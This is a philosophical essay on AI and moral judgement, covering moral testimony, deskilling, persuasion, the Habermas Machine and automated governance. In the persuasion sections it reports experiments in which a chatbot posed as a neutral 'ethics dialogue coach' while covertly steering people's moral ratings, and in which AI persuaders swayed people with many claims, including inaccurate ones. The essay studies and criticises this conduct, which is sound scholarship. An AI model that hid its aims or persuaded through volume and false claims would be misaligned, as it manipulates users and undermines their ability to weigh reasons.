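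In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) considers several explanations of why it seems odd for Eleanor to rely on her friend's moral testimony. There may be no moral knowledge for the friend to pass on, or testimony may be unable to transmit it. Or Eleanor may have reasons not to rely on her friend, because she ought to use her own moral understanding or because such reliance would damage her character. The philosopher Robert Hopkins, quoted in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, thinks that people can gain moral knowledge from testimony but that some other norm makes it illegitimate to form moral beliefs that way.

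Hills treats moral understanding as a set of abilities, including giving and following moral explanations and drawing moral conclusions for oneself. Eleanor lacks these abilities even if her friend is right. She can't say whether it is also wrong to eat eggs, oysters or a deer that has been hit by a car, because she doesn't know whether the trouble with meat is the killing, the suffering or the effect on the climate. She would have to ask her friend about each case. According to *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, Hills contrasts a virtuous person, who is her own moral compass, with someone who merely has access to one. A person with a reliable moral adviser on her phone would have access to a compass.

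The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) accepts that understanding is worth more than knowledge and that testimony gives only knowledge at best, but argues that this makes relying on testimony less than ideal rather than bad, and gives us no reason to disregard a reliable source. That seems right. If Eleanor's friend is reliable, she should stop eating meat now and work out the reasons later, because animals would otherwise suffer in the meantime. She should also sometimes prefer her friend's judgement to her own reasoning, such as when she has quarrelled with a colleague and knows she is too angry to be fair.

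So the value of understanding justifies asking a good machine for more than its verdict, but not ignoring the verdict. An LLM can supply more, since it will keep explaining why eating meat is wrong for as long as Eleanor keeps asking. But another paper, *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, argues that Hills's list of abilities is too narrow, partly because it can't account for the importance of first-hand experience. If so, neither a debate nor a machine's explanations can give Eleanor everything she needs, and visiting a slaughterhouse might teach her more than either.

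### Loss of moral skill

Following an explanation is easier than producing one, and people who only follow explanations may get out of practice at producing them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins cite the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who worries that machines could cause "moral deskilling". They connect this with Aristotle's view that people gain moral understanding through practice and that gaining it is part of a good life. Someone who let a machine settle every quarrel with her sister might always do the right thing but never learn to notice when her sister was hurt.

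Even if Formosa and Ryan are right that practising moral judgement doesn't justify making worse decisions, we may need moral skill to use the machine well. A user has to describe the case, and she may leave out something important if she doesn't notice it. She also has to recognise when the machine has gone wrong, which gets harder the longer she relies on it.

Direct evidence of moral deskilling would be hard to get, but medicine offers a parallel. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28% of patients before its introduction and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may explain the drop, and spotting a growth is not much like judging a quarrel. Still, it suggests that even experienced people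 can lose some of their skill within months of starting to use AI. Vallor herself thinks technology could also improve moral skills, depending on how people design and use it.

### Persuasion, manipulation and respect

The claim about respect has its roots in Kant, who held that we must never treat people merely as means, but always also as ends. His best-known example is a man who borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he can't. Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, explains that the lender can't agree to what the borrower is doing, because he doesn't know that it is happening. One can extend this to persuasion:

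1. We treat people as ends only if we influence them in ways that they could knowingly go along with.
2. Someone who is offered reasons can examine them and decide whether to accept them, so she can knowingly go along with the attempt to persuade her.
3. Someone who is deceived or forced cannot.
4. Therefore, offering reasons is compatible with treating people as ends, while deceiving or forcing them is not.

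This argument applies to verdicts that bind a person against her will, and to advisers who hide what they are trying to get her to do. It does not apply whenever someone asks a doctor, a priest or a chatbot what to do. If these advisers are open about their aims and she is free to ignore the answer, nobody has deceived or forced her.

Persuasion becomes manipulation when it works by getting around a person's ability to weigh reasons. A useful test is whether the attempt would still succeed if she knew how it worked and what it was for. Someone raising money for famine relief can tell a passer-by what £10 will buy, and this can persuade her even if she knows why he is telling her. If he falsely says that all her neighbours have given, the lie stops working once she learns it is false. A photograph of a starving child is harder to classify. It stirs her feelings, but it may also make her grasp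 a fact she had known only as a number, and it can do this even if she knows why he is showing it to her. The test isn't perfect, since flattery often works on people who know it is flattery.

### Steering by questions

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on hidden influence. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. Each participant then had eight five-minute conversations with a chatbot. In four of them, the chatbot discussed an act and tried to change the participant's rating, pushing for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. In the other four, it discussed neutral topics, such as whether dogs are better than cats.

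| Average rating | Before | Straight after | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot pushed for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot's instructions described it as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach" and told it to raise considerations through questions and comparisons, without ever revealing which way it was pushing. Many of these considerations, such as how much harm an act could do or what pressure the person was under, were good reasons. But the chatbot concealed its aim from the participants, so they could not knowingly go along with it. The chatbot therefore fails the Kantian test even if every question was fair.

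The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Teng and colleagues checked for this by separating high and low ratings in the neutral condition. Neither had moved significantly straight after the conversations, so drift doesn't explain the immediate change. But by the follow-up, the high ratings had fallen there too. The comparison also can't separate the effect of steering from that of discussing the case, since an even-handed talk about the manager might also have made people's ratings more moderate. The claim that participants were unaware of the manipulation rests on indirect evidence, namely that they rated both chatbots as equally likeable and convincing.

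### A chatbot with a moral theory

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave two versions of GPT-4o different principles. One argued as a utilitarian and the other as a deontologist, who holds that some acts are wrong whatever good they do. Participants discussed 20 dilemmas with one version and then gave their own verdict on each dilemma.

To measure the effect, the researchers separated two inclinations that ordinary dilemma scores run together. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would produce more good than harm, so the two theories disagree about it. In the other ten, a similar act would produce too little good, so both theories reject it. The method, which other psychologists had developed, assumes that a person decides by the consequences with probability U, and that when she doesn't, she rejects the harm on principle with probability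 D. If she rejects a share C of the acts that both theories reject and a share I of the acts on which they disagree, then

U = C − I

D = I/(1 − U)

Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts that both theories reject, and four of the ten on which the theories disagree, has a U of 0.5 and a D of 0.8. A perfectly consistent utilitarian has a U of 1, which makes the formula for D divide by zero. Lyu and colleagues had to leave out five participants for this reason.

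In the first experiment, 124 people answered the dilemmas alone, discussed them with a chatbot a week later, and answered them alone again two weeks after that. Straight after the discussions, the deontologist's group scored higher on D than the utilitarian's group by 0.90 standard deviations, and the utilitarian's group scored higher on U by 0.98. Two weeks later, the gaps had narrowed to 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the arguments, but the dilemmas were the same each time, so some participants may have remembered their answers.

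The second experiment, with 274 Americans, also asked about 11 policies that the chatbots had not discussed, including abortion rights, mandatory vaccination, the death penalty and restrictions on guns. The researchers estimated that the deontological chatbot, by raising people's deontological inclination, made them less willing to vote for every one of these policies. The utilitarian chatbot had no comparable effect on any of them.

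This may not be a sign of understanding, even though applying a principle to new cases is one of the abilities on Hills's list. It would be strange if a grasp of deontology counted against all 11 policies, since Kant defended the death penalty for murder. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the chatbot making people more reluctant to act. Every policy was presented as a change, so asking people about repealing existing laws would help to show whether they objected to the policies or only to change.

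### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on a UK policy, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

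| Persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned after training with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

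The AI's advantage came from quantity. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and the average number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups, this number predicted persuasive effect very closely. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments that also found facts to be a main source of AI's persuasiveness, but it reports conflicting results on whether tailoring messages to the listener helps.

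This is less encouraging than it first looks for those who value persuasion by reasons. Factual claims seem to have worked better than stories or charm, but they did not have to be true. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well than the total number, and inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with the feeling of having learned a lot. People whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think the partner had lied or made things up. So a participant could come away feeling that they understood an issue better when they understood it worse.

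In the last experiment, the AI and 18 professional canvassers tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a cause close to Singer's own. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years. The AI raised donations by about 21p per person compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised them by about 7p. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave. If the conversations had convinced people that they ought to give, some of that conviction would probably have lasted.

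The changes in opinion on the policies faded too. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. This counts against treating the immediate shift as a measure of understanding, whether the AI or a person produced it.

These results show that the three claims for debate can't be about success in persuading people, though they don't refute the claims. Persuasion respects a listener if she can check what she hears and answer it, and 294 words a message leave little room for either. Mill said that truth gets a fair chance only if people defend both sides "with equal talent and energy". A campaign with the best AI would break that condition if its opponents had only canvassers. Giving both sides the same system would restore the balance, but as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, the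 company supplying it could still decide which positions it would argue for.

### An assistant that asks

Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a middle position in a 2020 article on AI as a Socratic assistant. They object that Giubilini and Savulescu's moral adviser leaves the user too passive. Their assistant would instead question her until she reached her own conclusion. It would supply relevant facts, ask her to clarify her terms, point out faulty inferences, test her judgement against ethical considerations and warn her about her biases.

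Suppose Eleanor had asked this assistant about meat instead of asking her friend. It might ask whether she would object to an animal's painless death, and then whether her answer allowed her to eat oysters. By the end she might still be eating meat, but she could say why, and she would have practised the skills that Vallor fears we will lose. The assistant could also give her the most reasonable version of the farmer's side.

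But Teng and colleagues' chatbot also asked questions, claimed to be neutral and let people reach their own conclusions. A user could have mistaken it for the kind of assistant that Lara and Deckers describe, and only by reading its hidden instructions could she have learned otherwise. A Socratic assistant therefore deserves trust only if its developers publish its instructions and let outsiders test it. Even without hidden instructions, its choice of questions would favour some answers. Asking Eleanor about painless killing draws her attention to suffering, while asking what animals are owed might have led her to a different conclusion.

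Researchers could test such an assistant by checking what its users can do afterwards. A month after the conversation, they could ask Eleanor to explain her view, apply it to a new case, and state the best objection to it in terms that a farmer would accept. They could compare her answers with those of people who had received only a verdict and people who had argued the question with a farmer. Such an argument might also have changed the farmer's mind, which an assistant that talks only to Eleanor cannot do.

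## What makes deliberation fair, and what part can machines take in it?

Eleanor and the farmer don't have to agree about meat, but a country needs a rule about who gets the next donated kidney. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States changed its rule. In the early 2000s, the system considered how long patients had waited and how many years of life a transplant would probably add. Critics asked whether this discriminated against older people and overlooked urgent cases. Public consultations with the people affected led to a new formula with ten variables. Doctors and patient groups praised it, but the process took 20 years.

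Deliberation is the exchange and weighing of reasons among people who must decide something together. Philosophers worked out most of the conditions for fair deliberation before anyone seriously proposed including machines.

### Who may speak, and with what reasons

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) tried to derive the conditions from what people take for granted whenever they argue. In the 1980s he adopted a set of rules from the legal theorist Robert Alexy, which come to this:

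1. Anyone who can speak and act may take part.
2. Anyone may question any claim, introduce any claim, and express their attitudes, wishes and needs.
3. Nobody may use coercion to stop others from exercising these rights.

Someone who argues seriously for a rule implies that it can withstand objections. Suppose a transplant committee says, "We kept the older patients out of the room and convinced ourselves that the rule is fair to them." The first half of the sentence undermines the second, because the committee never heard from the people most likely to object. Habermas calls this a performative contradiction, a conflict between what someone says and what they must assume in saying it.

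The argument doesn't apply to a committee that imposes its rule without claiming to have justified it, because such a committee does not contradict itself. Even a committee that must listen to patients to justify a rule might not owe them a vote. Habermas's discourse principle, as quoted in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (Monti, 2026), goes further. It holds that the only valid norms are those that "meet (or could meet) with the approval of all" as participants in a practical discourse. The words "or could meet" matter because nobody can assemble every future kidney patient. Someone has to estimate what the absent patients would accept, and a machine might be good at that.

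Joshua Cohen, an American political philosopher, argued in 1989 that the rules of fair deliberation must give everyone the same power to propose, criticise and vote, and that differences in wealth and power must not affect people's chances to contribute. A patient who spends three days a week on dialysis may be allowed to attend every meeting but too exhausted to go. Cohen wanted people to look for reasons that would persuade everyone, but accepted that they might have to end with a vote.

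John Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993) argues that when citizens settle basic questions of justice, they owe one another reasons that they can reasonably expect others to accept as free and equal citizens. "Those who have waited longest should go first" is the right kind of reason, even if others reject it, but "my brother needs a kidney" is not, because it gives nobody else a reason to put him first. Rawls later allowed people to give religious arguments as long as they also gave reasons of this kind in due course. Some believers object that they must still supplement the reasons they actually hold with reasons they care less about. The requirement also leaves most of the kidney dispute open, since "save the most years of life" and "give everyone an equal chance" both meet it.

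### Who gets heard and believed

In the 1990s, the political theorist Iris Marion Young objected that people can follow rules like these and still shut others out. Calm, general, orderly argument is a style that educated people learn and are rewarded for. A patient who tells the committee in tears how she twice lost her place on the list may get her full five minutes while the members wait to get back to the argument. Young wanted deliberation to make room for storytelling, rhetoric and greeting, by which she meant publicly acknowledging the people one disagrees with. The committee might learn something about its rule from the patient's story that no statistic had shown.

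Stories can also mislead, since the most moving speaker may not have the strongest claim. The political theorist John Dryzek sensibly suggested admitting only forms of communication that do not coerce people and that connect the particular case to something more general. The patient's story makes that connection if it shows what the rule does to people like her.

Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than they deserve. Fricker's example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury refuses to believe Tom Robinson, a black man falsely accused of rape. She also describes people who can't make themselves understood because the shared vocabulary has no words for their experience, as happened to women who were sexually harassed before the term "sexual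 harassment" existed. Equal speaking time solves neither problem. Fricker asks hearers to correct for their own likely prejudices, and a moderator can help by asking people to restate what a speaker said before they reply.

With these amendments, and with the principle of charity and Mill's demand that opinions stay open to challenge, the conditions fit into a short checklist:

| Condition | What to check |
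|---|---|
| Inclusion | Can everyone affected take part, or send someone they trust? |
| Equal hearing | Do people get the same time and credibility, whatever their status or way of speaking? |
| Reasons given | Do people back their proposals with reasons that others could accept, including reasons told as stories? |
| Charitable response | Do people answer the most reasonable version of what others said? |
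| Freedom from pressure | Can people disagree without facing threats, deception or hidden steering? |
| Openness to revision | Can an objection change the proposal, and can people reopen the decision later? |

No real meeting fully satisfies all of these conditions, and they conflict with one another. The political scientist James Fishkin describes a trilemma among political equality, mass participation and thoughtful discussion. A national vote achieves the first two without much discussion. A carefully run meeting can give a few hundred people an equal voice and time to think, but it leaves out everyone else.

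### A fair procedure can give a wrong answer

For years, American laboratories estimated kidney function with a formula that adjusted black patients' results upwards. This made their kidneys look healthier than they were, so some patients qualified for the transplant waiting list later than they should have. The national transplant network banned the formula in 2022. If a committee had met all six conditions but relied on the formula in good faith, its procedure would have been fair, but its rule would still have wronged black patients. A surgeon who wrote the rule alone and happened to leave the formula out would have reached a better result, even though the procedure was less fair.

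Two votes can be equally fair but differ in how likely they are to produce the right answer. Suppose five people vote independently between two rules, one of which is better. If each has a 60% chance of choosing the better one, the majority will be right 68% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, perhaps because they all read the same misleading report, the majority will be right only 32% of the time.

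Fairness can still improve the answer. If the group includes a patient who knows that the report is wrong, and the others believe her, they are more likely to choose the better rule. Inclusion and equal hearing therefore matter for accuracy as well as for respect, though they can't supply information that nobody present has.

### A deliberative poll

Fishkin's own answer to the trilemma is the deliberative poll. The organisers survey a random sample of the public, give the participants balanced briefing materials, and let them discuss the issues in small moderated groups and question experts. They then repeat the survey. The result is meant to show what the public would think if it had time to consider the matter.

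In September 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues' project America in One Room brought more than 500 registered voters from across the United States to Texas for a long weekend to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, foreign policy and the environment. A control group of more than 800 people answered the same questions without attending. Among the participants, some of the most partisan proposals on both sides lost support from the people most likely to favour them. Republicans' support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the country fell from 79% to 40%, and Democrats' support for giving government bonds to newborn children fell from 62% to 21%.

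The control group makes it unlikely that events in the news caused these changes, but it can't show whether the reading, the experts or the discussion did. People who accept an invitation to spend a weekend on politics may also be unusually willing to reconsider their views.

In 2010, John Gastil and two colleagues reported that attitude changes in several earlier polls tended towards more cosmopolitan, egalitarian and collectivist views. That might mean that the briefings or the setting favoured one side, or that those views hold up better under discussion, but the changes alone don't show which.

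If Young's objection is right, the advantaged will pull everyone else towards their opinions. Robert Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues tested this in 21 deliberative polls, using 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue, and found no strong or regular movement towards the views of the advantaged. They run such polls themselves, so an independent check would be welcome, but this is a large body of evidence. The groups had trained moderators and prepared materials, which ordinary public meetings lack.

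The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that once the participants have changed their minds, they no longer think as the public does, so asking everyone else to adopt their conclusions means asking for blind deference. This objection would apply even to a perfectly run poll.

### How the Habermas Machine works

Deliberative polls are expensive, and a human mediator can deal with only a few people at a time. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested whether an LLM could do the mediator's work. Their system, which they named the Habermas Machine, is modelled on a caucus mediator, who meets each party privately and then proposes something that all of them might accept. Groups of about five people in the UK spent some 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure has six steps:

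1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words, usually with reasons.
2. An LLM writes 16 candidate statements for the group. The researchers had trained it on statements that earlier participants rated highly.
3. A second, smaller model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The program combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and selects a winner. It runs this simulated election several times, and the participants rank the winning statements themselves.
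5. Each person privately writes a critique of the statement that came top.
6. The system writes revised statements that take account of the critiques. The participants rank these too, and then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The program combines rankings using the Schulze method, which compares the candidate statements two at a time. A statement that beats each of the others in a majority vote wins. Sometimes no statement does, because majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The method then traces chains of victories from one statement to another, rates each chain by its narrowest victory, and picks the statement with the strongest chains. It also keeps near-copies of a statement from splitting the vote, which is useful when a single LLM has written all the candidates.

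The choice of this method is a moral one, like the choice of weights in Gips's robot. Suppose the smaller model could predict how strongly five people would agree with two statements, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Three people in the majority | Two people in the minority | Votes | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 6 each | 1 each | 3 | 20 | 1 |
| Statement B | 5 each | 5 each | 2 | 25 | 5 |

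With two candidates, the Schulze method is a plain majority vote, so A wins by three to two. Adding up the scores would select B, and so would a rule based only on the least satisfied person's score. The team had tried both kinds of rule in an earlier system. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues explain that adding scores assumes that strength of feeling can be compared between people, and that it rewards people who exaggerate. Those are good reasons for using rankings, but giving everyone an equal vote does not by itself protect a minority from A.

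### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in total. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to write the group's statement. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The human mediators received instructions and a bonus for winning, but they weren't professionals, and this experiment had no round of critiques. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, though people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

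In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 people in all, participants preferred the statement revised using their critiques to the first one in 64% to 68% of cases. They might have preferred it just because they had put more work into it, so the researchers also tested a version of the machine that was not given the critiques. People ranked the statements that used their critiques higher than those that did not.

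The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of an issue minus the percentage on the other. A group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. The average rose by about eight points after the discussions. In a group of five, one person switching from the minority to the majority raises the score by 40 points, so the average change is equivalent to about one such switch in every five discussions. When another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions with no mediator, agreement did not change. Something about the mediation therefore mattered, but it may not have been the AI, because opinions also converged in the rounds that the human mediators won.

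To see how the machine treated minorities, the researchers converted each text into a long list of numbers and measured how close it lay to "I agree" or "I disagree". One can write a statement's position roughly as

s = w·m + (1 − w)·M

where m is the average position of the minority's opinions, M is that of the majority's, and w is the minority's weight. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements, exactly in proportion, and 0.36 in the revised ones. If the majority is at +1 and the minority at −1, the first statement is at 0.42 and the revised one at 0.28, which is nearer the minority but still on the majority's side.

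The participants' own opinions moved the other way. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. This isn't necessarily unfair, since a majority may have the better arguments. The weight w measures only how far a text leans towards yes or no, so a statement could give a minority its full weight and still leave out the reason its members cared about most.

The last experiment was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, class and region. They discussed nine questions in three weekly sessions, without the expert evidence that such assemblies usually hear. Opinions shifted in the same direction across groups on five questions. Agreement with reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions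 on Brexit did not change. The researchers checked whether groups' opinions shifted further when the machine's statements leaned towards one side, and found no significant link. The estimated link was positive, however, and with so few groups they could have missed a modest effect.

### Is agreement the right goal?

According to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), Habermas told the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and that his name was apparently being used as advertising. Google DeepMind replied that it did not intend to use the name in future.

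Alessandro Volpe made one version of the theoretical complaint in a 2025 critique. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises his argument that Habermas treats consensus as something people presuppose when they argue, not as a goal to steer deliberation towards. People have to assume that reasons could bring them to agree, or there would be no point in giving any. It doesn't follow that they should adopt whatever text most of them would sign. A statement that kidneys should go to patients "fairly and according to need" would win wide approval because it leaves open which patients should get them.

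This objection applies to the system's simulated election, which selects statements for predicted approval. When the researchers removed components of the system one at a time, they found that the election contributed most to people's approval of the statements. They reply that a statement can report a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of the discussion. They found the statements informative in small groups, but in 2026 they conceded that large groups might get short, bland ones.

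Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, adds that the design keeps participation private and reduces people to writing opinions and rating texts. He also objects that the machine set the political agenda, because an LLM generated the questions. This is overstated, since the researchers wrote the examples the LLM worked from and vetted the results. But participants had no say in the questions, which falls short of Alexy's second rule.

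The surveys after each round give another reason for caution. In 60.3% of cases, participants said that their view had not changed. Yet in 66.6% of cases they chose the group's final statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. These figures overlap, so in at least 27% of cases a participant reported no change of view but preferred the machine's statement to their own. Perhaps the machine's statement was simply better written. But Monti warns that chatbots can gradually reshape the language in which people understand their own needs, and a person who adopts a machine's wording may also adopt its emphasis.

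Tessler and colleagues discuss several other weaknesses. The smaller model may misjudge the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. Young's objection applies here too, but nobody in the group can see the problem. The system also assumes that people state their opinions sincerely, and participants have little chance to build trust or empathy because they never meet. The paper describes the machine's statements as non-binding proposals that people can amend or reject.

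For larger groups, the paper suggests working in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would look for common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. This has the advantage that people could inspect the statements at every level, but it can also distort the outcome. If a simple majority decided each stage, a view could win with the support of six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, which is 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 people out of 1,000. Compromise statements should reduce this distortion, but nobody has yet shown by how much.

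People also may not want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a survey of 1,850 Germans in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The survey didn't show them any of a machine's work, so they were reacting to the idea. Still, if sceptics stay away, the group will be unrepresentative even if the AI mediates impartially.

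### Participant, mediator or judge

The checklist gives different results depending on the machine's role. As a participant, the machine argues for a position alongside people. As a mediator, it helps them find a position, and as a judge, it reads what they wrote and says who is right.

| | Participant | Mediator | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Keeps nobody out | Can include more people than a human mediator | Can read every submission |
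| Equal hearing | Fails unless someone limits its output | Equal votes, but may misread some people | Fails if order, length or style sways it |
| Reasons given | Offers reasons but has no stake in them | Gathers reasons, but selects for approval | Can write reasons, perhaps after the fact |
| Charitable response | Possible | Possible in its text, but people don't answer one another | Possible |
| Freedom from pressure | Only if its aims are public | Mostly | Only if people may ignore the verdict |
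| Openness to revision | Gives way too easily | Good on wording, poor on the question | Only if people can appeal |

Monti argues that a chatbot can't be a full participant in Habermas's sense. A speaker who makes a claim vouches for its truth, its moral rightness and her own sincerity, and others can challenge her on all three. A chatbot has no experience of the world to check its claims against, no social ties that would make it answerable, and no inner states to be sincere about. One can doubt parts of this, since an LLM that searches for evidence does check some of its claims. But the objection about answerability seems right. A chatbot that argues for a transplant rule will never need a kidney or have to face someone who does, even if the rule turns out to be cruel.

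A chatbot's arguments can still be useful. A patient can read its case for giving priority to people who have waited longest, decide that it is sound and put it to the committee as her own. The other members can then question her. Giving everyone an equal hearing is harder, because a system as prolific as the one in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments will crowd out everyone else unless the organisers limit how much it contributes.

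*Habermolt* (2026) extends participation through AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. Its rationale is that a mediator can process thousands of opinions, but people's limited attention restricts how much they can read, write and come back. Representatives would remove that limit and let a dialysis patient's views count on days she is too ill to attend. But she doesn't see the good objections put to her representative. It may revise her position without her learning why, or defend a position she would have given up.

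Mediation does best on the checklist, partly because it hides things that distort face-to-face discussion. Participants in a Habermas Machine group can't hear a speaker's accent or see her skin color, so a hearer with the kind of prejudice Fricker describes has fewer cues to act on. According to Tessler and colleagues, participants almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure. *Toward building deliberative digital media* (2024) warns that showing people an AI's consensus statement may still be "leading the witness", and the round of critiques only partly guards against this.

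A mediator can help a discussion without writing the group's position. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive political conversation an assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages, which the person could accept, change or ignore. The partners of people who had the assistant reported better conversations, and both sides became more willing to let opponents express their views. Policy positions did not change. That would be a failure by the Habermas Machine's measure of success, but these conversations came closer to charitable response than anything in the 2024 experiments, because people were answering one another.

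The role of judge fits the checklist worst, and a human judge would have much the same trouble. People addressing a judge have less reason to look for arguments their opponents could accept, since they only need to convince the judge. Mill's argument against closing a discussion also applies to a binding verdict. A majority vote binds the losers too, but they had a vote and can try again to persuade the others. The timing of a machine's assessment also matters. If the transplant committee's members write down and debate their own views before asking for the assessment, they can treat it as one more objection to answer. If they see it at the start, the patient with the unpopular point may never raise that point.

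## Could efficiency justify moral government by machines?

The United States took many years to change its rule for allocating donated kidneys, and patients died on the waiting list while the argument continued. A machine could have written a rule in an afternoon. If that rule had been as good as the one people eventually adopted, the long argument would have led to deaths without improving the result.

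Applied to every moral question a society has to answer, this thought leads to automated moral governance, in which a machine's moral rules or verdicts bind people who had no part in making them. The machine might write the kidney rule, set a compulsory levy for famine relief and decide whether doctors may help patients to die. One can state the case for it like this:

1. Deliberation among people is slow and costly, and it gives different answers to similar cases.
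2. A machine would be fast and cheap, and would treat similar cases alike.
3. Its verdicts would be at least as good as the ones people reach by deliberating.
4. If one way of settling moral questions is faster, cheaper and more uniform than another, and its verdicts are at least as good, it should replace the other.
5. Therefore, a machine should settle moral questions for everyone.

Premise 3 requires only that the machine be no worse than people, so the argument does not depend on Dietrich's stronger claim that machines would be a vast improvement on us.

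### What speed and uniformity are worth

The gains in premises 1 and 2 are real in some areas of government. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher gives the example of tax agencies, which often have too few staff to spot connections between different sets of financial records. A program can search the records and recommend whom to audit. Danaher also reports the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automation protects minorities, because officials who use their discretion may be biased without knowing it. Zarsky suggests that privileged people dislike automated decisions because they can't count on favourable treatment from a machine. Danaher doesn't endorse Zarsky's argument, since programmers can build their own biases into a system, but he thinks careful designers could reduce those biases.

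However, some of the time and effort spent on deliberation goes into finding things out. In a quicker process, the people who criticised the old kidney rule might never have had a say. Uniformity has a drawback too. If fifty regions each write their own rule, people can compare the results and copy the best, but they can't do that if one machine writes the rule for all fifty. Using an LLM doesn't guarantee uniformity either, as the tests that reworded moral questions showed.

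Speed and uniformity alone also can't support the conclusion. The philosopher David Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, makes a similar point about fairness. If democracy mattered only because it gives everyone an equal chance of influencing the result, we could toss a coin instead of holding an election, since everyone would then have the same chance, zero. Hardly anyone would accept that, so we must also expect people's opinions to be a better guide than a coin toss. Similarly, picking a kidney allocation rule at random and applying it to every patient would be faster and cheaper than any AI system, and just as uniform. Nobody wants that, so the argument depends mostly on premise 3.

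### Efficient at what?

Efficiency compares a result with the resources used to achieve it, so nobody can measure it without saying which result they want. Suppose 100 kidneys become available, equal numbers of younger and older patients need one, and a transplant gives a younger patient 15 more years of life and an older patient 7. One program gives every kidney to a younger patient. Another draws lots, so about half go to each group.

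| | Years of life gained | Older patients' chance of a kidney |
|---|---|---|
| Younger patients first | 1,500 | None |
| Lottery | About 1,100 | Same as younger patients' |

Someone who wants to save the most years of life will say the lottery wastes 400 of them. Someone who wants every patient to have an equal chance will say the first program fails half the patients completely. Making either program faster doesn't settle this, because the two critics disagree about what the program is for.

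Governments do pursue goals that people disagree about. A parliament can choose between the two programs by a narrow vote, and a machine can then pursue the chosen goal efficiently. In that case, people have settled the moral question and the machine is carrying out their decision. Efficiency can't justify letting the machine choose the goal as well, because efficiency can't be judged until there is a goal.

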